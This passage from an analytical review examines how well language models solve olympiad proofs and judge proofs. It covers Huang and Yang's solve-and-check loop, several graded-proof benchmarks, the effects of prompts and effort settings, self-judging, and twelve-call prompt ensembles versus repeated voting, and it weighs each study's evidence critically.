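The loop accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and stops if serious problems keep appearing. The researchers run the procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution. Mahdavi and colleagues later reused the checking prompt, under the name GIMO, as one of several prompts for testing proof judges.

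The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%. Five out of six is 83.3%, but their figure would fit 36 of the 42 available points, with one point for partial work on the sixth problem. For comparison, MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang conclude that the models already had strong mathematical ability and needed the loop to turn it into rigorous proofs.

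The loop also used far more computation than the baseline. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that each run takes around 20 rounds of criticism and revision, and that a single problem may need up to 100 runs. That can come to thousands of model calls. The comparison with 32 attempts therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the prompts rather than the extra computation. Huang and Yang also used hints when they first solved two of the problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. They later solved both without hints, using more computation.

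MathArena then ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. This test nearly meets the requirements for reliable elicitation, because the procedure was public before the competition took place and people other than its developers ran it.

A second outside test was less favourable. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had human experts grade proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the loop:

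| Problems | Number | Model alone | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 30 | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced: newly written | 18 | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| Advanced: altered from the 2024 Olympiad | 6 | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| Advanced: 2025 USA Olympiad | 6 | 33.3% | 52.4% |

Each problem is worth seven points, so the loop added about 15 points out of 210 on the advanced problems. Only about two of those points came from the 18 newly written problems. Novelty alone probably doesn't explain the small gain, since the loop had done well on two competitions that took place after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release. The new problems may have been too hard for it.

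### What the prompts did not fix

Dang and colleagues report that on 28 of the 30 advanced problems, the loop produced a solution that its own checker gave full marks in five separate calls, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Huang and Yang had expected repeated checks to catch nearly all critical errors. They would if each check missed errors independently, since even with a missed-error rate of 40%, only about 1% of flawed proofs would pass five checks. But the same model did every check, and it could miss the same mistake each time. The loop also revises a proof until the checker reports no more problems, so the flaws that remain tend to be ones the checker can't detect.

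Part of the trouble was a loophole in the checking prompt. In a run of their own, Dang and colleagues found an accepted solution that stated it was incomplete. The solving prompt had asked for rigorous partial results when the model could not find a full solution, and the checking prompt focused on whether every step was justified, so a sound partial proof could probably pass.

Dang and colleagues got better results by changing the procedure. Their system picks out the claims that an unfinished proof depends on, then sets each claim and its negation as separate problems, in new calls that do not include the original proof. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the advanced problems. Without this step, it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as many tokens on every problem as the full system used on its hardest one. An automatic grader gave both scores. Extra computation can't explain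 the difference, so the way the system organised the work must have mattered.

Prompting has helped models show what they could already do by giving them more room to work before answering, getting them to put correct answers in a form the scoring program recognised, and having them go back over their work. But it did not supply the missing idea for the sixth Olympiad problem, which involves covering a grid with tiles, and all three models failed it. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile lies wholly to one side or the other of the uncovered squares, and repeated checking and revising did not lead to a correct proof.

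Adding a checking step does not guarantee that the check is accurate. A model solving a problem can still benefit from an imperfect checker, because even a few correct objections may lead to a better proof. A proof judge's whole task is checking, so its checking errors can lead directly to wrong verdicts.

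## How well do models check proofs when they are simply asked?

Researchers measure those errors by giving a model proofs that people have already graded and comparing its verdicts with theirs. Most of the evidence comes from four collections of graded proofs. Luong and colleagues built IMO-GradingBench from internal Google models' proofs for the 30 advanced problems described above, which human experts had graded. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, which contains proofs by OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-R1. Mahdavi and colleagues compiled ProofArena, mostly from proofs already graded for MathArena. The Open Proof Corpus, by Dekoninck and colleagues, is the largest collection.

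| Collection | Proofs | Problems | Graders | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 | 30 at Olympiad level | Human experts | 0 to 7 |
| ProofBench | 435 | 145 from six competitions | Five experts; 41% of proofs graded more than once | 0 to 7 |
| ProofArena | 204 | Three competitions from 2025 | At least two people for most proofs, or official acceptance | Correct or incorrect |
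| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062 | 1,010, mostly from school competitions | 13 judges; about 10% of proofs graded twice | Correct or incorrect |

To calculate error rates, researchers have to turn scores from 0 to 7 into verdicts, and they use different cutoffs. Naik and colleagues count only a 7 as correct. Mahdavi and colleagues also count a 6, and solutions that would earn a 5 pass under the judging prompt for the Open Proof Corpus. So accepting a proof with one small slip can count as an error in one study but not in another.

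Scores also depend on which model wrote the proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 grade proofs by two much smaller models, and its grades were off by 0.49 points on average, compared with 0.96 on ProofBench. About 70% of the small models' proofs deserved a 0, and proofs that bad are easy to grade. The collections in the table are harder because stronger models wrote most of their proofs, and a strong model's mistakes tend to be less obvious.

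### The limit set by grader error

Mistakes in the human verdicts limit how high any judge can score. Two graders agreed 90.4% of the time, which, as calculated earlier, implies that each is right about 95% of the time. But Dekoninck and colleagues list 90.4% as the human score in their ranking of judges, and Mahdavi and colleagues call it the estimated accuracy of a human labeller.

The 90.4% is still a fair target for a model, because a model's score also measures agreement with a fallible grader. If the human verdicts are wrong at rate p and the model errs independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)(1 − p) + ep. With p at 5%, a perfect judge would score 95%. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best judge in the 2025 ranking, scored 89.3%, which implies a true error rate of about 6%. The open model Qwen3-235B scored 81.8%, which implies about 15%.

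These estimates probably overstate slightly how well the models check proofs. Most disagreements between graders arose because one of them had overlooked an error, and a model may well miss the same subtle errors that people do. If the model and the human grader both miss an error, the model's answer is marked correct.

Grader error distorts a judge's measured accuracy more when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a collection has 100 correct proofs and 900 flawed ones, and the graders mislabel 5% of each kind. Of the 140 proofs they label correct, 45 will be flawed. A perfect judge would reject these 45, so it would seem to wrongly reject almost a third of the proofs labeled correct. Its measured balanced accuracy would be about 84%.

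Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the Open Proof Corpus is unsuitable for testing strong judges. A majority vote over eight runs of gpt-oss-120b had already scored 87.7% on it, which left little room to measure improvement. They also found that surface features of the text predict many of its labels. They consider ProofArena's labels the most reliable, though 204 proofs is a small number for comparing judges that perform similarly.

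### Six models with ordinary prompts

Naik and colleagues used the other three collections. They tested two frontier models of early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high reasoning effort. They also tested four smaller open models, gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and 122 billion. Each model was given only the problem and the proof, with no reference solution, and judged every proof three times under each of three general prompts.

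Averaged over prompts and collections, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, a gap of 11 points between the weakest and strongest judges. The typical gap between a small model and a frontier model was smaller, at roughly six or seven points. This is because balanced accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally, and while the two groups' missed-error rates differed by 13.3 points on average, their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1.

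The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues read some of these failures and found that the judging model often repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and then endorsed it. In one case, gpt-oss-120b accepted an invalid combination of inequalities without checking it. The frontier models sometimes failed in the same ways, but less often.

Part of the gap may come from the effort setting, since the main comparison did not run the open models at high effort. When Naik and colleagues tested the open models at high effort on a subset of 400 proofs, their balanced accuracy and self-consistency both rose. But effort can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini got the top score at low effort.

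The small and frontier models differed more in self-consistency, by up to about 25 points. Even the most consistent small model, Qwen3.5-122B, was 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier model. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict in all three runs on 76.8% of the proofs, even with its best of the three prompts.

A judge can be this inconsistent because its verdicts vary slightly on every proof or because they vary a lot on some. If they varied equally on every proof, the share of proofs on which all runs agree would fall from 77% over three runs to about 54% over seven. Naik and colleagues ran two of the small models up to seven times on IMO-GradingBench and describe the decline as slow. This suggests that the models gave stable verdicts on most proofs, right or wrong, and inconsistent ones on a minority. Repeating the same prompt could therefore help only with that minority.

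### How the prompt changes the verdict

The three prompts set different tasks. IMOBench is the plain default described at the start. ProofBench7pt has the model grade against a rubric. GIMO, the step-by-step checking prompt from Huang and Yang's solving loop, instructs the model to count a solution as correct only if every step is rigorously justified.

GIMO brought missed errors close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2 at high effort was the worst affected. It lost 27.3 points of balanced accuracy, so its two error rates rose by a combined total of almost 55 points. Because few missed errors remained, nearly all of that rise must have been false alarms, and the model must have rejected more than half of the correct proofs.

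Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking a proof step by step may miss how the proof as a whole resolves what looks like a problem in one step. The standard written into the prompt may also matter. Human graders can give full marks to a proof that leaves routine steps to the reader, while under GIMO an incomplete justification is grounds for rejection. A strong model allowed to reason at length can probably find a step that could use more justification in almost any proof.

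Mahdavi and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in 2025, with other models. They report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Recall is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. They compared GIMO with the judging prompt from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC) and with General Summary, a prompt for checking solutions to mathematical problems in general. Each verdict is a majority vote over five runs on ProofArena. The last column follows from the other two:

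| Judge and prompt | Precision | Recall | Flawed proofs accepted for every 100 correct proofs in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, General Summary | 18.3% | 99.9% | 447 |
| Qwen3-30B, OPC | 22.9% | 100.0% | 337 |
| Qwen3-30B, GIMO | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64 |
| gpt-oss-120b, General Summary | 41.8% | 95.5% | 133 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OPC | 46.3% | 99.2% | 115 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GIMO | 94.1% | 45.1% | 3 |

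At most about one in six proofs in ProofArena is correct, so a judge that accepted every proof would have a precision of about 17% at most. Qwen3-30B with the General Summary prompt had barely higher precision. With GIMO, it accepted only a seventh as many flawed proofs but rejected 13% of the correct ones, which is a good tradeoff for a judge this lenient.

The same prompt made gpt-oss-120b too strict, and it rejected more than half of the correct proofs. GIMO seems to make every model reject more proofs. That would help a model that accepts too readily and harm one that was already fairly strict, so the best prompt would depend on the model.

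Small differences in wording affected precision much less than what the prompt asked the model to do. Mahdavi and colleagues tried five other ordinary prompts on Qwen3-30B, and precision stayed between 17% and 24%. Two variants of GIMO gave 55% and 56%.

A model can also have high accuracy even though every proof it accepts is flawed. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by gpt-oss-120b, all of them wrong, at the two hardest problems they tried from the 2025 USA Olympiad. GPT-5 rejected 41 and accepted seven, for an accuracy of 85%. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five runs stopped it from accepting flawed proofs.

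### Judging one's own proofs

Models tend to be less accurate when they judge proofs they wrote themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own. o3 and o4-mini were right about 86% and 87% of Gemini's proofs, so those proofs were not unusually hard to judge. Both also did worst on their own proofs. Qwen3-235B was the exception and did best on its own.

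Asking the same model again may not expose the problem. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Critiques by a different model were more informative. They separated correct from flawed proofs with a score of 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The score is the chance that a correct proof picked at random gets a better rating than a flawed one.)

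### Grades out of seven

Ma and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about open models than Naik and colleagues. They asked models to score each ProofBench proof from 0 to 7 and measured how far, on average, the scores were from the experts'. They also varied what the models could consult: nothing, a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. A marking scheme lists the points for each main step of a solution and the deductions for particular faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the human graders also used them.

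| Average error in points | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 2.63 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

After testing Qwen3-235B and an older Llama model, Ma and colleagues conclude that open models lag significantly behind proprietary ones at fine-grained grading. This is clearly true without a marking scheme, when Qwen3-235B's error was 2.63 points, almost a full point worse than o3's. A marking scheme roughly halved Qwen3-235B's error to 1.35 points. The difference between the two models was then under 0.3 points, so the conclusion is much weaker for graders that have a marking scheme.

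The marking scheme helped mainly by making the models grade less generously. Without help, Qwen3-235B's scores were 2.36 points too high on average, which accounts for most of its error. With the scheme, they were 0.04 points too high. o3 gave full marks to a proof on a 2022 Putnam problem, describing it as essentially correct. Given the reference solution and marking scheme, it found that a central inequality could fail and gave the proof one point.

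A marking scheme differs from a better general prompt because it supplies some of the mathematics and the graders' own conventions. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme, written by the same model from the same instructions, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. With the scheme and the reference solution provided, changing the general instructions changed the error by at most about 0.2 points, presumably because the scheme already specified how strict to be.

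### Why the gap looks larger in one study

In both studies the open models were too lenient, but one study asked for a yes-or-no verdict and the other for a score. To give a score, a model must also decide how much an incomplete proof is worth, which can be hard if it doesn't know how the solution should go.

Grading proofs on a finer scale is harder. When Luong and colleagues had models sort the proofs in IMO-GradingBench into four bands without a reference solution, the best result was o3's, which was right 54.0% of the time. Guessing would get about 25%. People find finer grading harder too. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to 2025 USA Olympiad problems and had two experts grade them. The experts gave the same score to 58% of the solutions and scores within a point to 85%.

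The strongest open model that Ma and colleagues tested as a grader dates from 2025, while Naik and colleagues used its 2026 successors. Because the tasks also differed, the two studies alone can't show how much of the difference in results comes from newer models.

A third study, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), measures both kinds of judgment on the same proofs. Grayzel gave judges a reference solution and counted a score of 6 or more as a pass. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human verdict on 87.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. The 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, so the models were about equally accurate. A verdict from gpt-oss-120b cost around a hundredth as much as one from Claude.

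The frontier models were still better at ranking the proofs by quality. Their scores correlated with the human grades at 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheaper models. This is consistent with the gap depending on how fine the judgment has to be.

Grayzel attributes the even result on pass or fail to the reference solution, which leaves the judge less to work out. That is plausible, but reference solutions helped little in other tests. When Dekoninck and colleagues added them, the accuracy of eight judges changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points, too little to rule out chance. Grayzel ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest effort setting, which may also have narrowed the gap.

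### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the frontier models in all of these comparisons, so the 87.7% describes early 2026 and is not a current limit. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports results for later models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 correct and 100 flawed proofs. The models labeled each step correct or incorrect, with accuracy ranging from 71.7% to 80.3%. The reference labels for the correct proofs depend less on human graders because formal versions of those proofs compile in Lean.

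Those scores look lower than the ones from early 2026, but the task is harder. A yes-or-no test gives full credit to a judge that rejects a flawed proof only because it misunderstood a sound step, while labelling the steps exposes the mistake. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on grading proofs out of seven, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

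## Can better prompts make a small model check proofs as well as a large one?

Nearly all of these scores come from prompts that were not tailored to the model using them. Naik and colleagues asked how much better the small models would do with prompts written for their weaknesses. They first searched for prompts that let gpt-oss-120b find mistakes it usually missed. They then built a procedure of twelve model calls and a vote, which a user could apply to an ungraded proof.

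### Two ways to accept a flawed proof

The small models that Naik and colleagues tested often accepted flawed proofs by repeating a faulty step and endorsing it, or by filling a gap in the proof themselves. For example, suppose a proof has shown that A > B and C > D, and concludes that A − C > B − D. This step is wrong, since for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 it would mean 2 > 3. A judge that checks by paraphrasing will restate the conclusion in slightly different words and move on. The result resembles a check, but the judge never looked for a case where the step fails.

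Filling a gap can hide a mistake as well. Suppose a proof shows that every prime factor of n divides x, and concludes that n divides x. This is false for n = 4 and x = 2, since the only prime factor of 4 is 2. The judge might reason that the prime factors are all different, so their product, n, must divide x. That would be a good argument if n had no repeated factors, but the proof never established this. The judge ends up approving a better proof than the one on the page. (Both examples are only illustrations.)

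A model can fail in either way even if it has the mathematics it needs. If it were asked whether one may subtract inequalities like this, it might well say no and give a counterexample. Naik and colleagues think the small models mostly have the necessary knowledge but don't apply the kind of check that a particular proof calls for. If so, an instruction that makes them apply it should help.

### The search for better prompts

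To test this, they had an AI coding agent run the search described earlier, looking for prompts that got gpt-oss-120b to name the real mistake in each of 140 flawed proofs. The agent also had 60 correct proofs. Of the twelve resulting prompts, one is the plain default, and most of the others give the model a narrower task.

Proof Repair has the judge act as an editor and identify, for each step, what would need to change if the step were wrong. The judge must reject the proof if it can name a specific change the proof needs. This makes some use of the judge's habit of filling gaps, because any argument it has to add now counts against the proof.

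Logic Chain Verifier has the judge identify the claim in each step and then its premises before deciding whether the claim follows. It also lists mistakes to look for, such as an implication used backwards or a simplifying assumption that drops a case. Having to write down the premises makes it harder for the judge to approve a step just by repeating it.

Extreme Skeptic relies mostly on severity. The judge starts by assuming the proof is incorrect and must reject it if any step leaves any doubt. Even a claim that seems obvious needs justification.

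These prompts make very different errors. When Naik and colleagues ran all twelve on the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, Extreme Skeptic missed few mistakes but rejected more of the correct proofs. False Lemma Verifier, which looks for counterexamples to a proof's lemmas, seldom rejected a correct proof but missed many mistakes. The plain default prompt missed the most mistakes.

### What one success in twelve attempts can show

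Extreme Skeptic exposed 108 of the 140 mistakes, and the other eleven prompts together exposed 29 of the remaining 32. (The paper's introduction says five mistakes were missed in the end, not three, which makes little difference.) The eleven prompts didn't have to be very good to do this. If each had only a 19% chance of exposing any given mistake, independently of the others, together they would expose about 29 of the 32 on average.

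The natural comparison is therefore with twelve runs of a single prompt, which Naik and colleagues don't report for this experiment. Repeating one prompt might have done well, since Mahdavi and colleagues found that at least one of several repeated judgments from the same model often identified the real mistake. Without the comparison, the 137 successes are no evidence that variety among the prompts mattered.

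Some of the prompts also contain more detail about the test proofs than a general instruction would. False Lemma Verifier tells the judge to test each lemma on small examples, which is good advice for almost any proof, but it also singles out lemmas about splitting trees (networks without loops) by removing an edge, and explains what happens when the tree is a star. Non-Sequitur Detector warns against the mistake about prime factors described above and six other specific patterns. The agent seems to have written these hints after seeing particular mistakes in the 140 proofs. The judge still has to find where the mistake is, but on those proofs the prompt already describes the kind of mistake to look for.

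The labels are another weak point, since the researchers checked only 15 of GPT-5 mini's descriptions of the mistakes. Even if all 15 were right, an error rate of up to about 18% across all the labels would still be plausible. A wrong label could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong or an incorrect one to be marked right.

Qwen3.5-35B sometimes rejected a flawed proof without naming the right mistake. It flagged 90 of the 140 proofs, but its objections matched the labelled mistake in only 84.6% of those. It therefore identified the labelled mistake in about 76 of the 140 proofs, or 54%, compared with 98% for gpt-oss-120b. Counting verdicts alone would also have given it credit for the other 14 or so, where it objected to something else. Kong and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. When they required a sound explanation and the right location as well as the right verdict,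 the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 65.1 out of 100.

gpt-oss-120b did name the right mistake in nearly every proof, so the search is still good evidence that the default prompt was hiding an ability the model already had.

### Twelve calls and a vote

A user can't simply reject every proof that draws an objection under one of these twelve prompts, because prompts this severe also produce objections to many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore searched again, this time for a prompt ensemble, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for combining the verdicts. The result uses eight prompts and twelve calls:

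| Prompt | Calls | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General Grading | 5 | Estimate a score out of seven and accept only a seven |
| Per-Step Grading | 1 | Read in order and stop at the first step that is wrong or seriously unjustified |
| Skeptical Grading | 1 | Look hard for a real flaw, ignoring gaps that are easy to fill |
| Entailment Analysis | 1 | Compare what the problem asks for with what the proof proves |
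| Per-Claim Analysis | 1 | List every claim and decide whether any doubtful one is fatal |
| Theorem Usage Analysis | 1 | Check the conditions of every theorem the proof uses |
| Topic-Specific Grading, first version | 1 | Be lenient about computation in geometry and strict about cases in number theory and combinatorics |
| Topic-Specific Grading, second version | 1 | Check for missing cases, with extra checks for number theory |

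Several of these prompts are milder than the ones from the first search. Skeptical Grading, for instance, tells the judge to accept what a reasonable mathematician would accept, while Extreme Skeptic tells it to reject on any doubt.

The procedure accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it, so it takes five rejections to reject one. General Grading has a lot of influence because its five calls can reject a proof even if the other seven accept it. A specialised prompt has much less influence. If only Theorem Usage Analysis detects a misapplied theorem, the flawed proof passes by eleven votes to one, although the first experiment would have counted that detection as a success. The first experiment therefore doesn't show how well the ensemble catches mistakes, which has to be tested separately.

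That evidence is good. On ProofBench, the best of the three general prompts gave Qwen3.5-35B a balanced accuracy of 75.5% and a self-consistency of 76.8%. The ensemble raised these to 85.2% and 92.0%. Measured by balanced accuracy, the model's elicitation gap was therefore at least 9.7 points with a budget of twelve calls. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble missed 14% of errors and had a false-alarm rate of 14%, for a balanced accuracy of 86%.

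The open models improved on all three collections, including models the researchers had not used to tune the prompts. Naik and colleagues report gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency. These are presumably averages over the collections, since Qwen's accuracy rose slightly more than that on ProofBench. The ensemble also helped when they counted scores of 6 as well as 7 as correct, so the gain doesn't depend on treating every small slip as an error.

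Naik and colleagues take the transfer between models as a sign that the failures are general weaknesses of small judges rather than quirks of one model. This is a reasonable reading, and the transfer is the study's best evidence that the procedure does more than fit its tuning data. They applied the procedure to these models without changing it, and it judged most of the proofs correctly and usually gave the same verdict on repeated runs. That comes close to reliable elicitation, at least for competition proofs.

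But this experiment scored only verdicts, so the ensemble's 85% accuracy doesn't mean that it finds the real mistake that often. In the first experiment, which used different prompts and proofs, Qwen named the labelled mistake in just 54% of the flawed proofs. The verdict may be enough for someone who only needs to filter out bad proofs, but an author who wants to fix a proof needs to know where the mistake is.

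### Variety, repetition and effort

Twelve calls use more computation than one, and the new prompts contain more advice than the old. Naik and colleagues ran two controls on both Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120b to separate these effects.

The first control was a single run of one long prompt that merged all the ensemble's instructions. It did about as well as the ordinary prompt, so the instructions alone weren't enough. A judge with a dozen things to check in one response may check each one superficially, or settle on a verdict early and go through the rest of the list as a formality.

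The second control kept the twelve calls but used the best single prompt for all of them. The researchers chose the number of favourable votes needed for acceptance after seeing the results, which gave this control an advantage the ensemble didn't have. The ensemble still had higher balanced accuracy and self-consistency. This comparison, which the first experiment lacked, is fairly strong evidence that using different prompts helps. It doesn't show that finding them takes an elaborate search, because neither control tests a simpler varied ensemble, such as four runs of each of the three general prompts.

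Part of the gain in self-consistency comes from how the votes add up. Suppose seven of the twelve prompts always lead the model to accept a certain proof and five always lead it to reject. The tally is always seven, one short of the eight needed to accept, so the procedure always rejects. With twelve runs of a single prompt that leads to acceptance seven times in twelve, the average tally is also seven, but it reaches eight or more about 39% of the time, so the verdict would often change when a user repeated the procedure. Differences between prompts can therefore make the final verdict steadier even when each prompt is no better than the one it replaced.

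A simpler alternative is to raise the model's reasoning effort. On a sample of 400 proofs, the ensemble without high effort beat a single high-effort call on both measures, except that the single call had higher balanced accuracy for gpt-oss-120b. This weakens the case for using the ensemble with that model, since a user could get more accuracy by changing one setting. Adding the ensemble to high effort still improved results, so the two are not complete substitutes.

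Repeating a single prompt can also work much better than the control suggests if the rule for combining verdicts suits the task. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found this with other models in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. (This is a different Huang from the one behind the solving loop.) They ran one ordinary checking prompt twelve times and rejected the proof if any run reported an error. They also tried a progressive version, which needs at most seven calls. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds a mistake.

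Their score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, and it is low if either share is low:

| Model | Procedure | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | One run | 0.52 | 3,100 |
| Qwen3-30B | Twelve runs | 0.77 | 40,700 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive | 0.79 | 11,700 |
| GPT-5 mini | One run | 0.78 | 3,000 |
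| GPT-5 mini | Twelve runs | 0.87 | 35,700 |
| GPT-5 mini | Progressive | 0.85 | 7,100 |

(The token counts are weighted by price, so an input token counts for an eighth of an output token.)

Running the same prompt several times and taking a majority vote had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge rarely finds a subtle error. If it finds one in only two of twelve runs, a majority vote still accepts the proof, while a rule that counts any single objection would reject it. That rule also produced more false alarms, mainly from the weaker model.

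These gains are at least as large as those from the tuned ensemble, and they required no prompt search. The models and scores differ, so the results don't show which method is better. But a small model can clearly have much more ability than its poor default score suggests, and repetition alone can bring it out. The progressive version also shows that directing the judge's attention helps. It did about as well as twelve full readings while using between a fifth and a third of the tokens, and its instructions for the smaller parts do little more than specify which lines to check.

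In two later studies, reorganising the work also helped more than repeating it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite each proof as a set of small modules. Each module states its premises, conclusion and the argument between them, and the model checks it in a separate call. The researchers compared this with an ordinary judge on 200 competition proofs, running each method eight times and counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it. Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged fewer sound steps.

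The other study, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), used gpt-oss-120b itself for every procedure it compared. It measured how many flawed proofs each procedure caught while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones. On 108 proofs of Putnam competition problems, a single judge could stay within that limit only by accepting everything. A vote among 16 runs caught 38.4% of the flawed proofs. OSVerify, a procedure in which a proposer looks for possible errors and a validator assesses them, caught 70.4%. It also beat voting when the two used the same number of tokens. Because of the limit on false alarms, OSVerify's higher catch rate didn't come from simply rejecting more proofs.

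### Is the small model now as good as a frontier model?

Naik and colleagues conclude that the ensemble lets a model like Qwen3.5-35B perform about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that checking proofs doesn't require a frontier model. Whether they are right depends on what is being compared.

The small models had twelve calls per verdict and prompts developed by searching for their weaknesses, while the frontier models had one call and general prompts. Frontier models are also sensitive to prompts, as GPT-5.2's losses under GIMO showed, so they could conceivably gain from better ones. If each model should be tested under the conditions in which it does best, the study has found a good procedure for the small models but hasn't yet looked for one for the frontier models, so it can't show that the two have equal ability.

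The unequal treatment matters less to someone deciding what to buy. At the prices in Grayzel's comparison, twelve calls to gpt-oss-120b cost about an eighth as much as one call to Claude Opus 4.7. A buyer who can get the same accuracy from the ensemble at that price has little reason to care that the large model might have done better with twelve calls.

The models' accuracy isn't the same in every respect, though. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted only 5%. (Naik and colleagues mistakenly describe the 14% as well below GPT-5.2's figure.) But the small model also had the lowest false-alarm rate of any judge in the comparison. That trade-off is reasonable for a teacher who doesn't want to mark good work wrong, but it would be a bad one for a training reward, where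 missed errors do more harm.

Errors in the human grades may also make the small models look closer to the large ones than they are. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases from IMO-GradingBench in which their progressive procedure had rejected a proof that the graders called correct. They sorted the judges' objections by hand:

| Judge | Real, critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
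| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the stronger models' "false alarms" were mistakes that the graders had overlooked, while nearly all of Qwen3-30B's really were false. If the same holds for the models that Naik and colleagues tested, the benchmark counts some of the frontier models' correct judgements as errors, and their true accuracy is higher than their scores. Nobody has done this review for gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble, so the size of the effect is unknown. But it would favour the frontier models, so a gap of only a few points on this benchmark is weak evidence that the models are equally accurate.

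The tuning data raise a similar doubt. Naik and colleagues tuned the ensemble on proofs from one of the three collections they later used to test it. Different attempts at the same problem often contain similar mistakes, so even the unused proofs in that collection are not entirely new. The gains on the other two collections are better evidence, although one of them, ProofArena, is small. It has at most about 34 correct proofs, so changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by about 1.5 points.

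So the claim holds in a limited form. On competition proofs, a small model using twelve calls and tuned prompts can match the balanced accuracy of some early-2026 frontier models using one call and general prompts. This is still a large improvement on the default scores, and it required no training.

### Why combining judges often fails

Other research on combining judges points the opposite way. Mahdavi and colleagues had several models pick the best of eight proofs for each of 60 problems. Each model judged every proof repeatedly, and more judgments per proof helped, up to about 20 to 30. But averaging different models' scores rarely beat the best single model. The exception was an average that included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection. That training probably gave the small model information the others lacked.

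A likely reason is that the models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The errors of its nine judge models overlapped so much that together the models were worth only about two independent votes. Rewording the prompt for all nine hardly changed this, and asking them to reason step by step slightly increased the overlap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that when judges share blind spots, adding more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

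The same danger applies to repeated runs of one model. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) points out that if a model consistently applies the wrong test to a proof, voting just makes the wrong verdict more stable. In that study, majority voting lowered one of gpt-oss-20b's scores on altered solutions from 76.3% to 32.0%. Voting alone can't explain such a large fall if the score is a plain accuracy and the votes came from the same kind of run as the single answers. A correct answer loses a majority vote only if it appears in no more than half the runs, so with an average accuracy of 76%, the majority verdict should be right for at least about 53% of the solutions. Something else probably changed as well, but the general warning is still sound.

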